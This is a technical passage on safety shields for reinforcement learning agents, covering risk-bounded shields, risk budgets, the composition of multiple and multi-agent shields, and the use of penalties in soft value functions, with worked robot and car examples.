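Here Pr(hₖ) is the probability of reaching this point in the run, V_min(sₖ) is the minimal value of the state, and Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) is the smallest risk still achievable after the policy's choice dₖ. The total may not exceed δ minus the minimal value of the starting state. When a choice would push the total over that limit, the shield permits only the safest actions.

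For the delivery robot with a 10% bound, the first short leg adds 0.05 to the risk. The robot reaches the second leg with probability 0.95, so a second short leg adds 0.0475, for a total of 0.0975. A third would bring the total to 0.1426, so the shield blocks it. In the lift example, however, the shield allows policy C, because the stairwell door on either floor adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the bound, and the shield never counts both floors in the same run.

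A delivery robot can exploit the same gap by choosing its first leg with a fair coin toss. If it then takes the short way twice, it falls in 12% of runs. The running total ends at 0.071 if the toss picks the short way and at 0.074 if it picks the long way. Each total omits the later risk that would have followed the other outcome, so neither reaches 0.1 and the shield never intervenes.

The optimistic shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, but it guarantees only that, in any single run, the choices it allows are ones some safe policy could have made.

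The pessimistic shield treats the policy as if it behaved as dangerously as possible on all other branches. It keeps a running total, or credit, of how much safer the policy has been than the worst possible one, and permits risky choices only when this credit reaches the worst policy's risk minus δ. The worst delivery policy falls with probability 0.1426, so the robot needs a credit of 0.0426. Taking the long way on the first leg lowers the worst case to 0.0975 and gives a credit of 0.0451, so the robot can take the short way on both remaining legs. It cannot take the short way first, even if it would have taken the long way on the last leg. In the lift, the shield blocks the stairwell door on both floors. Every policy behind a pessimistic shield is safe, and the shield interferes only when some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far.

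Saturated shields lie between these two. A shield is saturated if it is safe and no other safe shield allows all the same policies plus at least one more. In the lift, a shield that allows the stairwell door on the east floor and blocks it on the west floor is saturated. So is a shield that does the reverse, and so is one that lets the policy choose the stairwell door with a probability of up to 30% on the east floor and up to 70% on the west. Each of these allows policies that the others block, so none is more permissive than the others, and someone has to decide how much risk the robot may take on each floor.

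Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every environment and every bound that some policy can meet. The general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm, so in practice they build shields that approach saturation. They start from a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add choices from a log of the agent's behaviour one at a time, each with the history that led to it. After each addition, they compute the risk of the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow, and discard the addition if that risk exceeds the bound. The order matters because a useless choice added early can leave too little room under the bound for a valuable one later.

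An online version starts without a log and must update the shield only after each episode ends. If it updated the shield during an episode, a robot that reached the east floor could have the stairwell door there added to the shield, which would be safe as long as the west floor stayed closed. A robot that reached the west floor could likewise have the door there added. Policy C would then fall in every run, even though the shield was safe after every update.

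### What these shields allow in practice

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on the same corridor, battery and drone tasks as in their zero-risk measurements. They used agents trained on reward alone, cautious agents, and agents that act at random. Each table cell gives the probability of the forbidden outcome, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allows, over episodes of 50 steps. The "fixed margin" shield is a variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield that limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio. The last three columns show constructed shields, which Heck and colleagues prove safe. The memoryless version decides from the current state alone.

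| Task, agent and bound | Risk without a shield | Zero-risk | Fixed margin | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, reward only, 10% | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 10% / 20% | 10% / 20% | 0% / 2% |
| Corridor, reward only, 20% | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 94% | 12.5% / 97% | 12.5% / 74% |
| Battery, reward only, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% | 5.0% / 85% | 4.4% / 84% |
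| Small drone task, reward only, 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% | 5.4% / 24% |
| Small drone task, random, 20% | 96.2% | 0% / 72% | 5.2% / 84% | 0% / 72% | 0% / 72% | 2.7% / 81% |
| Large drone task, reward only, 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 20.0% / 74% | 0% / 16% |

The fixed-margin shield is unpredictable. In the battery task it blocked nothing and left the risk at almost ten times the bound. In the large drone task it met the bound and allowed more choices than any of the safe shields, but this could not have been known without checking that particular agent. The constructed shields never exceeded the bound, and for the agents trained on reward they usually allowed far more than the zero-risk shield. For the random agent in the small drone task, the online and offline shields allowed no more than the zero-risk shield, probably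 because such an agent seldom repeats a history. The memoryless shield, which ignores the history, allowed 81% of that agent's choices instead of 72%. In the second row, the corridor agent already satisfied the 20% bound without a shield, yet the offline shield still blocked 3% of its choices.

With the optimistic shield, the reward-trained agent crashed in 58.6% of runs in the large drone task, far above the 20% bound. The pessimistic shield allowed practically the same choices as the zero-risk shield in every task. Its worst-case assumption leaves little room for risk when an environment has many ways to fail.

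Memory and speed were manageable at this scale, with tasks of between 15 and 87,000 states. The zero-risk shield answered 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, including simulation time. Offline shields answered 1,600 to 2,300 and online shields 700 to 1,800. The constructed shields with a history needed between 40 and 432 megabytes, while the zero-risk shield needed at most about 10. Longer episodes slow the online shields because they have more history to process. In the small drone task, 200-step episodes reduced their speed to about 300 queries per second, which is still fast enough for many robots. The amount of data the offline shields needed was also manageable, and in most cases they came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of logged behaviour.

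### Carrying a risk budget

All these shields have to guess what the policy would do on branches they cannot observe. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the policy declare it instead. Their shield adds a number q to the state, the risk budget, which is the largest probability of the forbidden outcome that the policy may still incur from here on. At the start, q equals the risk bound. Along with each action a, the policy declares a budget q′(s′) for every state s′ that could come next. The shield accepts the declaration if

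Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q and q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

The sum runs over the possible next states, and β(s′) is an upper bound on the minimal value of s′. The first condition prevents the policy from assigning more risk, on average, than its current budget. The second prevents it from assigning a next state less risk than any policy could achieve from there. In a forbidden state β is 1, so the policy must assign a budget of 1 to each outcome in which the robot falls.

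The delivery robot starts with q = 0.1. If it takes the short way, it falls with probability 0.05 and needs a budget of 1 for that outcome. This leaves 0.05 to spread over the 95% of cases in which it survives:

(0.1 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.0526

A second short leg costs another 0.05 and leaves

(0.0526 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.0028

Taking the short way on the third leg would again carry a risk of 0.05, more than the 0.00277 that remains, so the shield doesn't let the robot choose it with certainty. But the robot may choose at random, because the condition then weights each action's risk by its probability. It may take the short way with a probability of up to 0.00277 / 0.05 ≈ 5.5% and the long way otherwise. At that maximum, the risks on the three legs are 5%, 4.75% and 0.25% of all runs, which add up to the bound of 10%.

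If the robot takes the long way on the first leg, its budget stays at 0.1, and it can still take two short legs afterwards. The shield therefore permits short legs in any order. It restricts the robot because of risks it has already survived, which was Könighofer and colleagues' complaint about shields with memory. But a bound on the risk of the whole run requires this, because runs in which the robot fell on the first leg count toward that risk.

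By the first condition, the average budget over all possible runs never rises above its starting value δ. A run that has reached a forbidden state holds a budget of 1 from then on, and no budget is ever negative, so the fraction of runs that have reached a forbidden state can't exceed the average budget, and is therefore at most δ. This bound holds at every step, so it also holds for the run as a whole. It also holds during training, whatever the policy has learned.

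The argument holds only if β is a true upper bound. Value iteration, the usual way to compute minimal risks, approaches the correct values from below, so a robot using it could declare a budget too small for the danger ahead. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use newer variants that give reliable upper bounds. They also require β to be consistent from one step to the next, so that a policy whose budget is at least β always has an allowed choice. The worst-case threshold, by contrast, could block every choice under a 5% bound.

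### What memory and randomness add

At the start of the third leg, the robot is in the same place whether it has taken zero, one or two short legs, but its budget is 0.1, 0.0526 or 0.0028. A shield that considers only the location must treat all three cases the same way. If it blocks the short way on the third leg, it also blocks it for a cautious robot whose budget would cover it. If it allows the short way there, it has to block it on an earlier leg. The budget replaces the full history with a single number.

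Randomising lets the policy use the rest of its risk budget. Two short legs and a long one give an expected return of about −4.66. Taking the short way on the last leg 5.5% of the time raises this to about −4.56, the best return possible under the bound. The gain is small here, but it grows when single actions carry large risks. If the short way had an 11% chance of a fall on each leg, a robot under a 10% bound would have to take the long way on all three legs, nine steps in total, unless it could randomise, which would let it take the short way on one leg about 91% of the time.

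Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if β is exact, the best policy behind their shield achieves the same return as the best policy that meets the risk bound. If β is approximate, the return approaches this optimum as β improves, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the bound. The randomisation is inside the shield's actions, which can be mixtures such as "short with 5.5%, long with 94.5%". Once the state includes the budget, the learner itself needs neither memory nor randomness to reach the optimum.

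*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which extends budgets to models with estimated probabilities, states the result more strongly. It says that every policy the shield admits is safe and that the shield admits every safe policy. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues because their theorem covers shields that receive only the history and the proposed action, while this shield also receives the budgets a policy declares. In the lift, policy A declares a budget of 1 for the east floor and 0 for the west. These average 0.5, so the shield accepts them, and the robot may use the stairwell door on the east floor. Policy B declares the reverse. Policy C would need a budget of 1 on both floors, which averages 1, so the shield rejects its declaration while the robot is still in the lift. Without these declarations, a shield could not distinguish A from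 C on the east floor, because the history and proposed action are the same for both.

Any safe policy has acceptable declarations, namely its actual probability of failing from each next state. These probabilities average to its present risk, so they always satisfy the first condition. But a finished policy that outputs only actions makes no declarations, so someone has to supply them. If an engineer gave both floors a budget of 0.5, the shield would let the robot use each stairwell door only half the time, which would change both A and B. To avoid changing such a policy, the engineer would have to compute its risk from every state, which would already show whether it was safe. The theorem therefore still applies when someone attaches a shield to an existing policy without analysing it. Budgets avoid the problem when the policy learns to output declarations during training.

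The policy has more to learn with this method because it must choose budgets as well as actions, and the state includes a continuous number. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method with proximal policy optimization on a data-buffer task, four grid worlds and a version of *Pac-Man* whose safety model had about 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within their risk bounds, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%, throughout training. They also earned clearly more reward than two standard algorithms for expected-cost limits, which learned to respect the constraint but made little progress on the task. In most environments the shielded agent learned only slightly more slowly than one without a shield. The exceptions were two grid worlds in which the direct route runs through lava. The unshielded agent found that route almost at once, while the shielded agent took much longer to find the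 way around.

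## Combining several shields

Two correct shields can fail when they run together, even if their safety models are exact. This matters because a robot usually faces more than one hazard, and it would be convenient to build a separate shield for each. One engineer could keep the robot from falling down a stairwell, another could keep it from running into a furnace, and a third could add a shield later without redoing their work.

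### Two hazards and one cell

Suppose a robot in a hall can take a detour to the post room or enter a narrow cell, where it can neither stop nor turn back. If it goes left in the cell, it runs into the furnace, and if it goes right, it falls down the stairwell. Each engineer uses the removal algorithm to compute a shield for an absolute constraint.

| State | Actions and next states | Stairwell shield allows | Furnace shield allows | Both allow | Joint shield allows |
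|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | detour → post room; enter → cell | detour, enter | detour, enter | detour, enter | detour |
| Cell | left → furnace; right → stairwell | left | right | none | none |
| Post room | wait → post room | wait | wait | wait | wait |

Each shield is correct for its own hazard. From the cell, the robot can avoid the stairwell by going left and the furnace by going right, so both shields treat the cell as viable and let the robot enter. Once it is inside, no action is allowed by both shields. If they run in sequence as post-shields, the second one determines the final action. If the furnace shield runs second, it changes every "left" to "right", and the robot falls down the stairwell.

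A joint computation puts the furnace and the stairwell in the same forbidden set. In the first round it adds the cell, because both ways out lead into the set. It leaves out the hall because of the detour. The joint shield therefore blocks the entrance to the cell, which neither separate shield had any reason to do. (Value functions computed separately for the two hazards have a similar problem, since each rates the cell as safe.)

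The proof that a single shield is correct rests on two facts. Allowed actions lead only to viable states, and every viable state has at least one allowed action. When two shields run together, the first fact survives, because an action that both allow leads only to states that are viable for each hazard. The second may not. If W_A and W_B are the sets of states viable for hazards A and B, and W_AB is the set from which some policy can avoid both, then

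W_AB ⊆ W_A ∩ W_B

and the left side can be smaller. In the example, the cell belongs to W_A and W_B but not to W_AB.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) states the same inclusion for a broader class of rules, which can also require the robot to reach something. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) states that the two sides are equal when the separately computed strategies combine without conflict. For two shields that enforce absolute constraints, combining without conflict means that every state in W_A ∩ W_B has an action that both shields allow. The robot can then stay in W_A ∩ W_B forever, and the engineers can combine the shields by keeping only the actions that both allow.

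If the shields have no common permitted action in some states, the engineers can still reuse them. *Stability in Graphs and Games* (2016) warns against only intersecting the permitted choices. The algorithm must also find the states that can lead to an empty intersection. For shields, this means running the removal algorithm again with the conflicting states as the new forbidden set. *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (2016) presents three variants of this approach. Each solves the game for every hazard separately, combines the solutions, and then solves the joint game, which is easier because the separate solutions have already ruled out many choices.

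The second computation still covers the joint state space, which can be much larger than either original state space. If one safety model tracks 1,000 combinations of position and battery level, and another tracks 1,000 positions of a forklift, the joint model may need a million states. Even checking for conflicts requires looking at combinations of states from the two models.

The problem also arises with continuous movement. Control engineers often use control barrier functions, which limit a system's inputs at each moment so that it stays in a safe set. Several such functions are compatible if some input satisfies all of them. According to *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025), early methods merged several functions into one without addressing whether they were compatible. The paper's method constructs functions that are compatible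 from the start.

### Adding up risk bounds

Suppose each shield allows a little risk, and keeps the probability of its own hazard at or below 5% over the whole run. The probability of at least one accident is then at most 10%, because

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

If the two accidents are independent and each has a probability of exactly 5%, the probability of at least one is 9.75%. It is 10% if they never happen in the same run and 5% if they always happen together. The 10% bound holds in all three cases, so the engineers do not need to know which one applies, but the bound becomes weaker as hazards are added. With twenty hazards at 5% each, it is 100%. An operator who wants a total of 5% could allow each of the twenty hazards 0.25%, but this may make every shield very strict.

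Each shield's bound still holds when the two are combined, because it covers every policy, including one whose choices another shield has already restricted. But this only helps if the robot always has a choice that both shields allow. In the cell, the stairwell shield would let the robot go right at most 5% of the time, and the furnace shield would let it go left at most 5% of the time. The robot has to go left or right, so a robot that always enters the cell cannot meet both bounds, even by choosing at random.

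It could meet them by entering the cell in only 10% of runs and tossing a fair coin inside. It would then fall in 5% of runs and burn in another 5%, for a total of exactly 10%. To permit this, a shield needs more information than the minimal risk for each hazard. Both minimal risks in the cell are zero, but no single policy achieves both, because the two risks there always add up to 100%. A shield with a separate risk budget for each hazard would therefore have to compute which pairs of risks a single policy can achieve.

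### Allowing what either shield allows

Two shields can also concern the same hazard. Heck and colleagues, for example, build permissive shields by combining small shields that each allow one risky choice. The join of two shields allows a choice if at least one of them does, while the meet allows it only if both do.

Shields that enforce the same absolute constraint can be safely combined by allowing every action that at least one of them allows. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) restates a known result that the union of all shields for a constraint is itself a shield for that constraint, and the most permissive one. Any action that one shield allows leads only to viable states, and every other shield for the same constraint also works from those states. The policy can therefore follow one shield now and another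 on the next step.

With a risk bound above zero, the join of two safe shields can be unsafe. In the earlier lift example, where the risk bound is 50%, one safe shield allows the stairwell door only on the east floor, and another allows it only on the west floor. Their join allows both doors, so a robot that always takes the stairwell door falls every time. Each shield alone already allows the full 50% risk, but on a different floor, and the join adds the two risks together. Heck and colleagues therefore have to check the risk again after every join.

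The meet is safe because it allows only policies that both original shields allow, and those policies are already safe. When it blocks a choice, it falls back on the actions with the lowest risk of the forbidden outcome. In Heck and colleagues' framework, all the shields concern the same forbidden outcome, so they share this fallback and the meet always leaves at least one action available. The stairwell and furnace shields have no common fallback, since the safest action for one is the worst for the other.

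The meet is safe but may not be useful. In the lift, the meet of the two shields blocks the stairwell door on both floors and leaves the entire risk bound unused. Heck and colleagues also consider the join and meet of all saturated shields. The join is exactly the optimistic shield, which can break the bound. The meet allows at least everything that the pessimistic shield allows, and they conjecture that the two are identical.

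### One shield per agent

When several robots share a space, a natural design is to give each its own shield. Contradictory restrictions on one robot, like those in the cell, cannot then arise, because each shield restricts only its own robot's actions. But the safety of one robot's action may depend on what the others do at the same moment.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example in which two agents each choose between two actions, and only one of the four combinations is unsafe. The agents could be two robots on opposite sides of a narrow doorway. Each can go or wait, and they collide only if both go. A shield that must protect its robot whatever the other does has to block "go". If both robots have such a shield, neither ever gets through, although one could safely go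 while the other waits.

A joint shield would solve this by checking both actions together, but the robots would have to communicate at every step. Its computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. Brorholt and colleagues avoid both problems with assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for verifying a large system one component at a time. They put the agents in a fixed order and assign each agent i a local safety property φᵢ. Its shield must guarantee φᵢ, but may assume that all earlier agents keep their own properties:

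assuming φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φᵢ₋₁, agent i guarantees φᵢ

Before computing the shield for agent i, the algorithm removes from the model all behaviour that the earlier agents' guarantees rule out. By the theorem, if every local shield exists and their combination leaves the agents an action in every state, the shields together guarantee all the local properties. Agent 1's shield assumes nothing about the other agents, so its property holds. Agent 2's shield relies only on agent 1's guarantee, so its property also holds, and the same argument applies to each later agent. The order prevents circular reasoning, in which each robot at the doorway goes because it assumes the other will wait.

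The agents do not need to see the whole system, but a local shield can treat an observation as safe only if every full state that could produce it is safe. Otherwise, a robot at the doorway that sees only itself would count having gone as safe, because that is safe whenever the other robot has waited. Engineers must also choose the local properties by hand, and together these must imply the global rule. Brorholt and colleagues call finding them an art and leave automating it to future work.

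Their main example is a line of cars, numbered from back to front. Each controlled car sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Once per second it brakes, coasts or accelerates, and it must keep that distance above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars collide, both stop and no longer respond to commands. At first, no local shield exists for any car with another controlled car behind it, because it cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after a collision it cannot keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The solution is to let each car assume that the cars behind it keep their distance, which their own shields guarantee.

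Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a joint shield for three cars, two of them controlled. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. After they reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the 200-metre maximum, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

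Brorholt and colleagues' second example is a chemical plant with ten production units, where no tank may overflow and the two units that supply consumers must not run dry. Those two units cannot guarantee this alone because their outside supply is too small. The researchers therefore required that no unit run dry, so that each could rely on the units upstream. Computing the shields took less than a second, but the added requirement makes them less permissive, since the original task allowed the other eight units to run dry.

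The guarantees also help with training. If the shields ensure that no car hits the one ahead, a car's safety and reward depend only on what happens in front of it, so the cars can learn one at a time, starting at the front. In the line of ten cars, where cost measures the distances between cars, this method reached a cost of 26,435, while random choices with the same shields reached 71,871. A standard multi-agent algorithm without shields reached 16,854 in its best run, but its cars drove so close together that they risked a crash. In the plant, one-at-a-time training with shields reached a cost of 172, and the same unshielded algorithm reached 291.

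### Contracts with circular assumptions

A fixed order does not suit every team, since two agents may need to rely on each other. Adalat and colleagues allow this with a contract that gives every agent an obligation, such as "always wait", and lets each agent assume that all the others meet theirs. They check the whole contract at once to rule out the faulty reasoning at the doorway.

The check requires that the obligations together imply the global safety rule and that the agents can meet them from the starting state. To test the second condition, the algorithm builds a joint model that combines the environment with one automaton per obligation, each of which records whether its agent has broken its obligation. It then removes states as for a single shield, with one extra requirement. A state stays only if the algorithm can give every agent its own non-empty list of actions such that every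 combination of listed actions leads only to remaining states.

At the doorway, the lists "go or wait" for the first robot and "wait" for the second pass this test. The lists "go or wait" for both fail because they allow both robots to go. The algorithm rejects them even though going would be safe for each robot under the assumption that the other waits. The safety proof is the same as for a single shield, because the run never leaves the states the algorithm has kept, and no agent has broken its obligation in any of them.

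The agents do not need to communicate at run time if each can work out its current list from its own observations and the contract in force. The safety model must also contain every transition that matters to the obligations. During training, the agents can try several certified contracts and favour those that yield the most team reward, but they may switch only between episodes, because switching mid-episode could leave them in a state that the new contract does not cover.

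Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. A program generated candidate contracts and kept those that passed the check. The last column shows whether ordinary separate shields, which are designed for the worst-case behavior of the other agents, can enforce the same rule.

| Task | Global rule | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Ordinary separate shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
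| Line of cars | Keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | Possible |
| Trains on a single track | No deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Possible |
| Joint food collection | No failed attempts to load | 4,097 | 390 | Possible |
| Routes on a grid | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | Impossible |
| Warehouse | Give way to robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 | Impossible |
| Doors with pressure plates | Runner can always get back | 2 | 1 | Impossible |

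In the last task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it arrives. Without a contract, the holders may leave at any time, so the runner can never safely enter a doorway. The certified contract obliges each holder to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can allow it to cross.

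Where ordinary separate shields were possible, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and their results approached those of a shielded controller that chose all the agents' actions centrally. Adalat and colleagues ran each setting only three times. In the four tasks that allowed a comparison, training with the same learning algorithm took 0.73 to 1.04 hours with contracts and 0.77 to 1.06 hours with ordinary shields. These times exclude building the library of contracts.

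That library saves communication at run time but still needs the large computation that a joint shield requires, because the check covers the joint state space and the automata for all the obligations. The program may have to repeat this computation for many candidates. The line of cars in these tests had two controlled cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps below 20. Brorholt and colleagues' model had speeds from −10 to 20 and gaps of up to 200, and their joint computation was already too slow for two controlled cars.

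### When an agent breaks its contract

Both theorems assume that every agent obeys its shield. An agent might break its obligation because its brakes fail, or because someone replaced its software with a version without a shield.

A fixed order limits the damage because each agent relies only on earlier agents, so a violation can undermine the guarantees of later agents but not those of earlier ones. In the chemical plant, a unit that runs dry may cause the units downstream to run dry, while the units upstream keep their guarantees. In the line of cars, however, a car that hits the one ahead can leave that car unable to keep its own distance. The cars further back are still protected if their safety model includes the sudden stop after the collision, but otherwise they may crash too.

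With circular assumptions, one agent's violation can invalidate every agent's guarantee. If a holder steps off its plate, the door closes and the runner loses its way back, even though the runner has followed its own shield throughout. Adalat and colleagues define each agent's list of actions only for the states that their algorithm keeps, so a violation that leads to any other state may leave the agents with no list to follow. A deployed system would need a separate emergency action, such as stopping, and some way for the other agents to detect the violation in time. Ordinary separate shields do not depend on the other agents' good behaviour, so at the doorway, a robot with such a shield would still be waiting when the other robot broke the rules.

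## Putting avoidance into a single soft value function

A shield keeps the constraint outside the policy. The other method puts it into the reward, as a penalty p for each fall. The resulting soft value function should keep the robot from falling even before it is combined with those of other tasks. How well it does so depends on the size of the penalty relative to the temperature and, less obviously, on where the randomness in the environment comes from.

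### What a finite penalty does

At the start of the last delivery leg, the long way is worth −3. The short way is worth −1 − 0.05p, because the robot falls and pays the penalty in 5% of cases. The softmax formula then gives

P(short way) = 1 / (1 + exp((0.05p − 2)/τ))

At p = 100 the short way is worth −6, so its expected loss is twice that of the long way. The robot still takes the short way 4.7% of the time at τ = 1 and 27% at τ = 3.

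| Temperature | Short way taken at p = 100 | Chance of a fall on the leg | Penalty needed to make the short way one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 178 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.24% | 316 |
| 3 | 27% | 1.3% | 869 |

The probability of taking the short way falls exponentially as the penalty grows, so a fairly small penalty makes it rare. Each further tenfold reduction takes another 46 points of penalty at τ = 1 and another 138 at τ = 3. But the probability never reaches zero, so no finite penalty satisfies an absolute constraint here.

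A penalty that works at one temperature can fail at another. Suppose an engineer sets the penalty to 316 at τ = 1 and later raises the temperature to 3 so that the robot explores more. The robot then takes the short way about one time in a hundred instead of one in a million.

### Why the entropy bonus causes the difficulty

A robot that maximizes reward without an entropy bonus always takes the better way. On the last leg, any penalty above 40 keeps it off the short way. On the first leg the threshold is 46, because a robot that falls there also avoids the six steps of the other two legs.

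In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this for deterministic systems with discounted rewards. They assume that a system in a doomed state fails within some fixed number of steps, T. A large enough finite penalty then makes every optimal policy both safe and optimal among the safe policies. In the proof, raising the penalty lowers the value of every doomed state without limit, while a viable state keeps at least the value a safe policy can achieve from it. Beyond some penalty, entering a doomed state is therefore never worthwhile. Larger penalties do no harm in theory, since a policy that never fails never incurs them.

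The required penalty can still be very large, because it may come up to T steps after the mistake, and discounting over T steps multiplies it by γ^T. The car from the earlier example needs 40 metres to stop. If it starts braking just too late, it takes almost four seconds to reach the cliff. With ten decisions per second and γ = 0.9, a penalty for going over the edge counts for about 1.5% of its size when the car has to decide whether to brake. Some models have no limit T. For example, in a smooth model of a balancing pole, a pole that is barely past the point of recovery can take arbitrarily long to fall.

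With a large enough penalty, every viable state has a higher value than every doomed one. A single cut-off on the value function then recovers the set of viable states that a shield would compute in advance. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, because very large ones can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems.

When outcomes are random, the threshold depends on their probabilities. On the last delivery leg it is 2 divided by the chance of a fall, which gives 40 for a 5% chance, 2,000 for 0.1% and two billion for one in a billion. An engineer who underestimates the chance of a fall will set the penalty too low. To build a zero-risk shield, the engineer only needs to know that a fall is possible.

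### Large penalties with an entropy bonus

Massiani and colleagues (2025) extend this analysis to soft value functions. An action is unsafe if it leads from a viable state to a doomed one. They prove that for any temperature and any δ above zero, some finite penalty gives every unsafe action a probability of at most δ and brings the policy as close as desired to the best soft policy that obeys the constraint exactly. As in the delivery leg, raising the penalty lowers the soft Q-values of unsafe actions without limit, while those of safe actions stay above some floor, so the softmax gives unsafe actions less and less probability.

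Here δ limits the probability of one action at one step, not the risk over a whole run. If a robot makes ten decisions per second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe action, the chance that it has taken at least one unsafe action is 3.5% after an hour and 58% after a day.

The second result avoids this problem by removing the randomness after training. Above a finite penalty, a policy that always takes the most likely action is completely safe. With four actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 25%, so it must be safe once every unsafe action is below 25%. Getting unsafe actions below 25% takes a much smaller penalty than making them very rare. On the last delivery leg, the long way is the most likely choice for every penalty above 40, at any temperature.

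Both results assume that actions have deterministic effects. If the short way had a 0.1% chance of a fall, then at p = 100 it would be worth −1.1, and taking it would be the robot's most likely action. A robot that always chose its most likely action would then take the short way every time and still have a 0.1% chance of falling on each trip.

Entropy also benefits safety. A policy that obeys the constraint chooses only among safe actions, so its entropy in any state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions there. This limit is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 next to a cliff, where three of the four moves are safe, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in open ground. Each step beside the cliff therefore reduces the agent's entropy bonus by up to 0.29τ, so the agent tends to stay away from the edge even when the shortest path runs along it.

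Massiani and colleagues first showed this in a small grid world with three cliff cells in the middle of the bottom row and a target column on the right. The agent loses one point for every step outside the cliff and the target. In one version, a fence prevents the agent from entering the cliff. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely path moves away from the fence and takes longer to reach the target. At very high temperatures, the agent may not go to the target at all.

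The other version has no fence and instead penalizes the agent for entering the cliff. Higher penalties made the policy safer and higher temperatures made it less safe, so the penalty had to grow with the temperature. The test's design makes this effect strong because an agent that enters the cliff stays there forever, with no penalty per step and the full entropy bonus, just as it would in the target. Only the entry penalty makes the cliff worse than the target. If a fall ended the run instead, the agent would also lose its future entropy bonus, and this loss would grow with the temperature.

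The other two tests used neural networks trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for soft value functions. In the first, a pendulum starts upright and earns more reward the closer it leans to 40 degrees, an angle its motor is too weak to hold. It fails if it passes 90 degrees. In the second, a simulated one-legged robot hops forward and must stay upright. At each temperature, the researchers trained 25 policies without noise. They then had each policy take its most likely action, added random noise to the motor commands, and ran 100 episodes. The table shows the average share of episodes without a failure.

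| Task | Largest noise added | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (largest command 2) | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | 1.0 | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | 1.8 | 0% | 67% | 89% | 85% |
| Hopper (largest command 1) | None | 93% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 31% | 54% | 92% | 83% |

Policies trained at moderate to high temperatures withstood much more noise than those trained at τ = 0.1, because they kept further from failure. The pendulum stayed more upright and the hopper took smaller, slower steps, so both earned less reward. Some hoppers trained at high temperatures learned to stand still.

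This robustness has been observed but not proved, and the hopper results varied a lot between training runs. Even without noise, hoppers fell in 7% of episodes at τ = 0.1 and in 11% at τ = 1. The theorem applies to the exact soft value function, which a trained network only approximates.

Raising the temperature therefore makes unsafe actions more likely for a given penalty, but it also moves the most likely path away from danger. Deploying the stochastic policy brings both effects. An engineer who instead deploys the most likely action, and raises the penalty along with the temperature, can get the safer path without making unsafe actions more likely.

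### Infinite penalties

If no finite penalty reaches zero probability, the designer could try an infinite one. Most algorithms cannot handle infinite values, but in linearly solvable problems they cause no trouble. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, describes these problems in terms of costs instead of rewards. The system has passive dynamics P₀, which describe how it moves when nobody controls it. The controller chooses new probabilities for the next state, and pays a state cost q plus the KL divergence between its choice and the passive dynamics. Desirability, written z, is the exponential of minus the optimal cost-to-go (the temperature here is 1). It satisfies a linear equation,

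z(s) = exp(−q(s)) · Σ P₀(s′ | s) · z(s′)

and the optimal controller gives each next state a probability proportional to P₀(s′ | s) · z(s′).

A forbidden state with infinite cost has a desirability of exp(−∞) = 0. The optimal controller multiplies by this zero, so the probability of entering the state is exactly zero. The designer needs no threshold or tuning, and a computer can easily store a zero. *Topology-Guided Path Integral Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control in Cluttered Environment* (2016) also allows infinite costs in a method for steering around obstacles.

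The zeros also spread backwards. If every possible next state has zero desirability, the sum in the equation is zero, and so is the desirability of the present state. When each action has only one possible result, this resembles the removal algorithm for shields, and an infinite penalty changes a soft policy in the same way as a pre-shield. In a task that ends only at a goal and penalizes every step, states from which the robot can never reach the goal also get zero desirability.

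### Noise that the controller can rewrite

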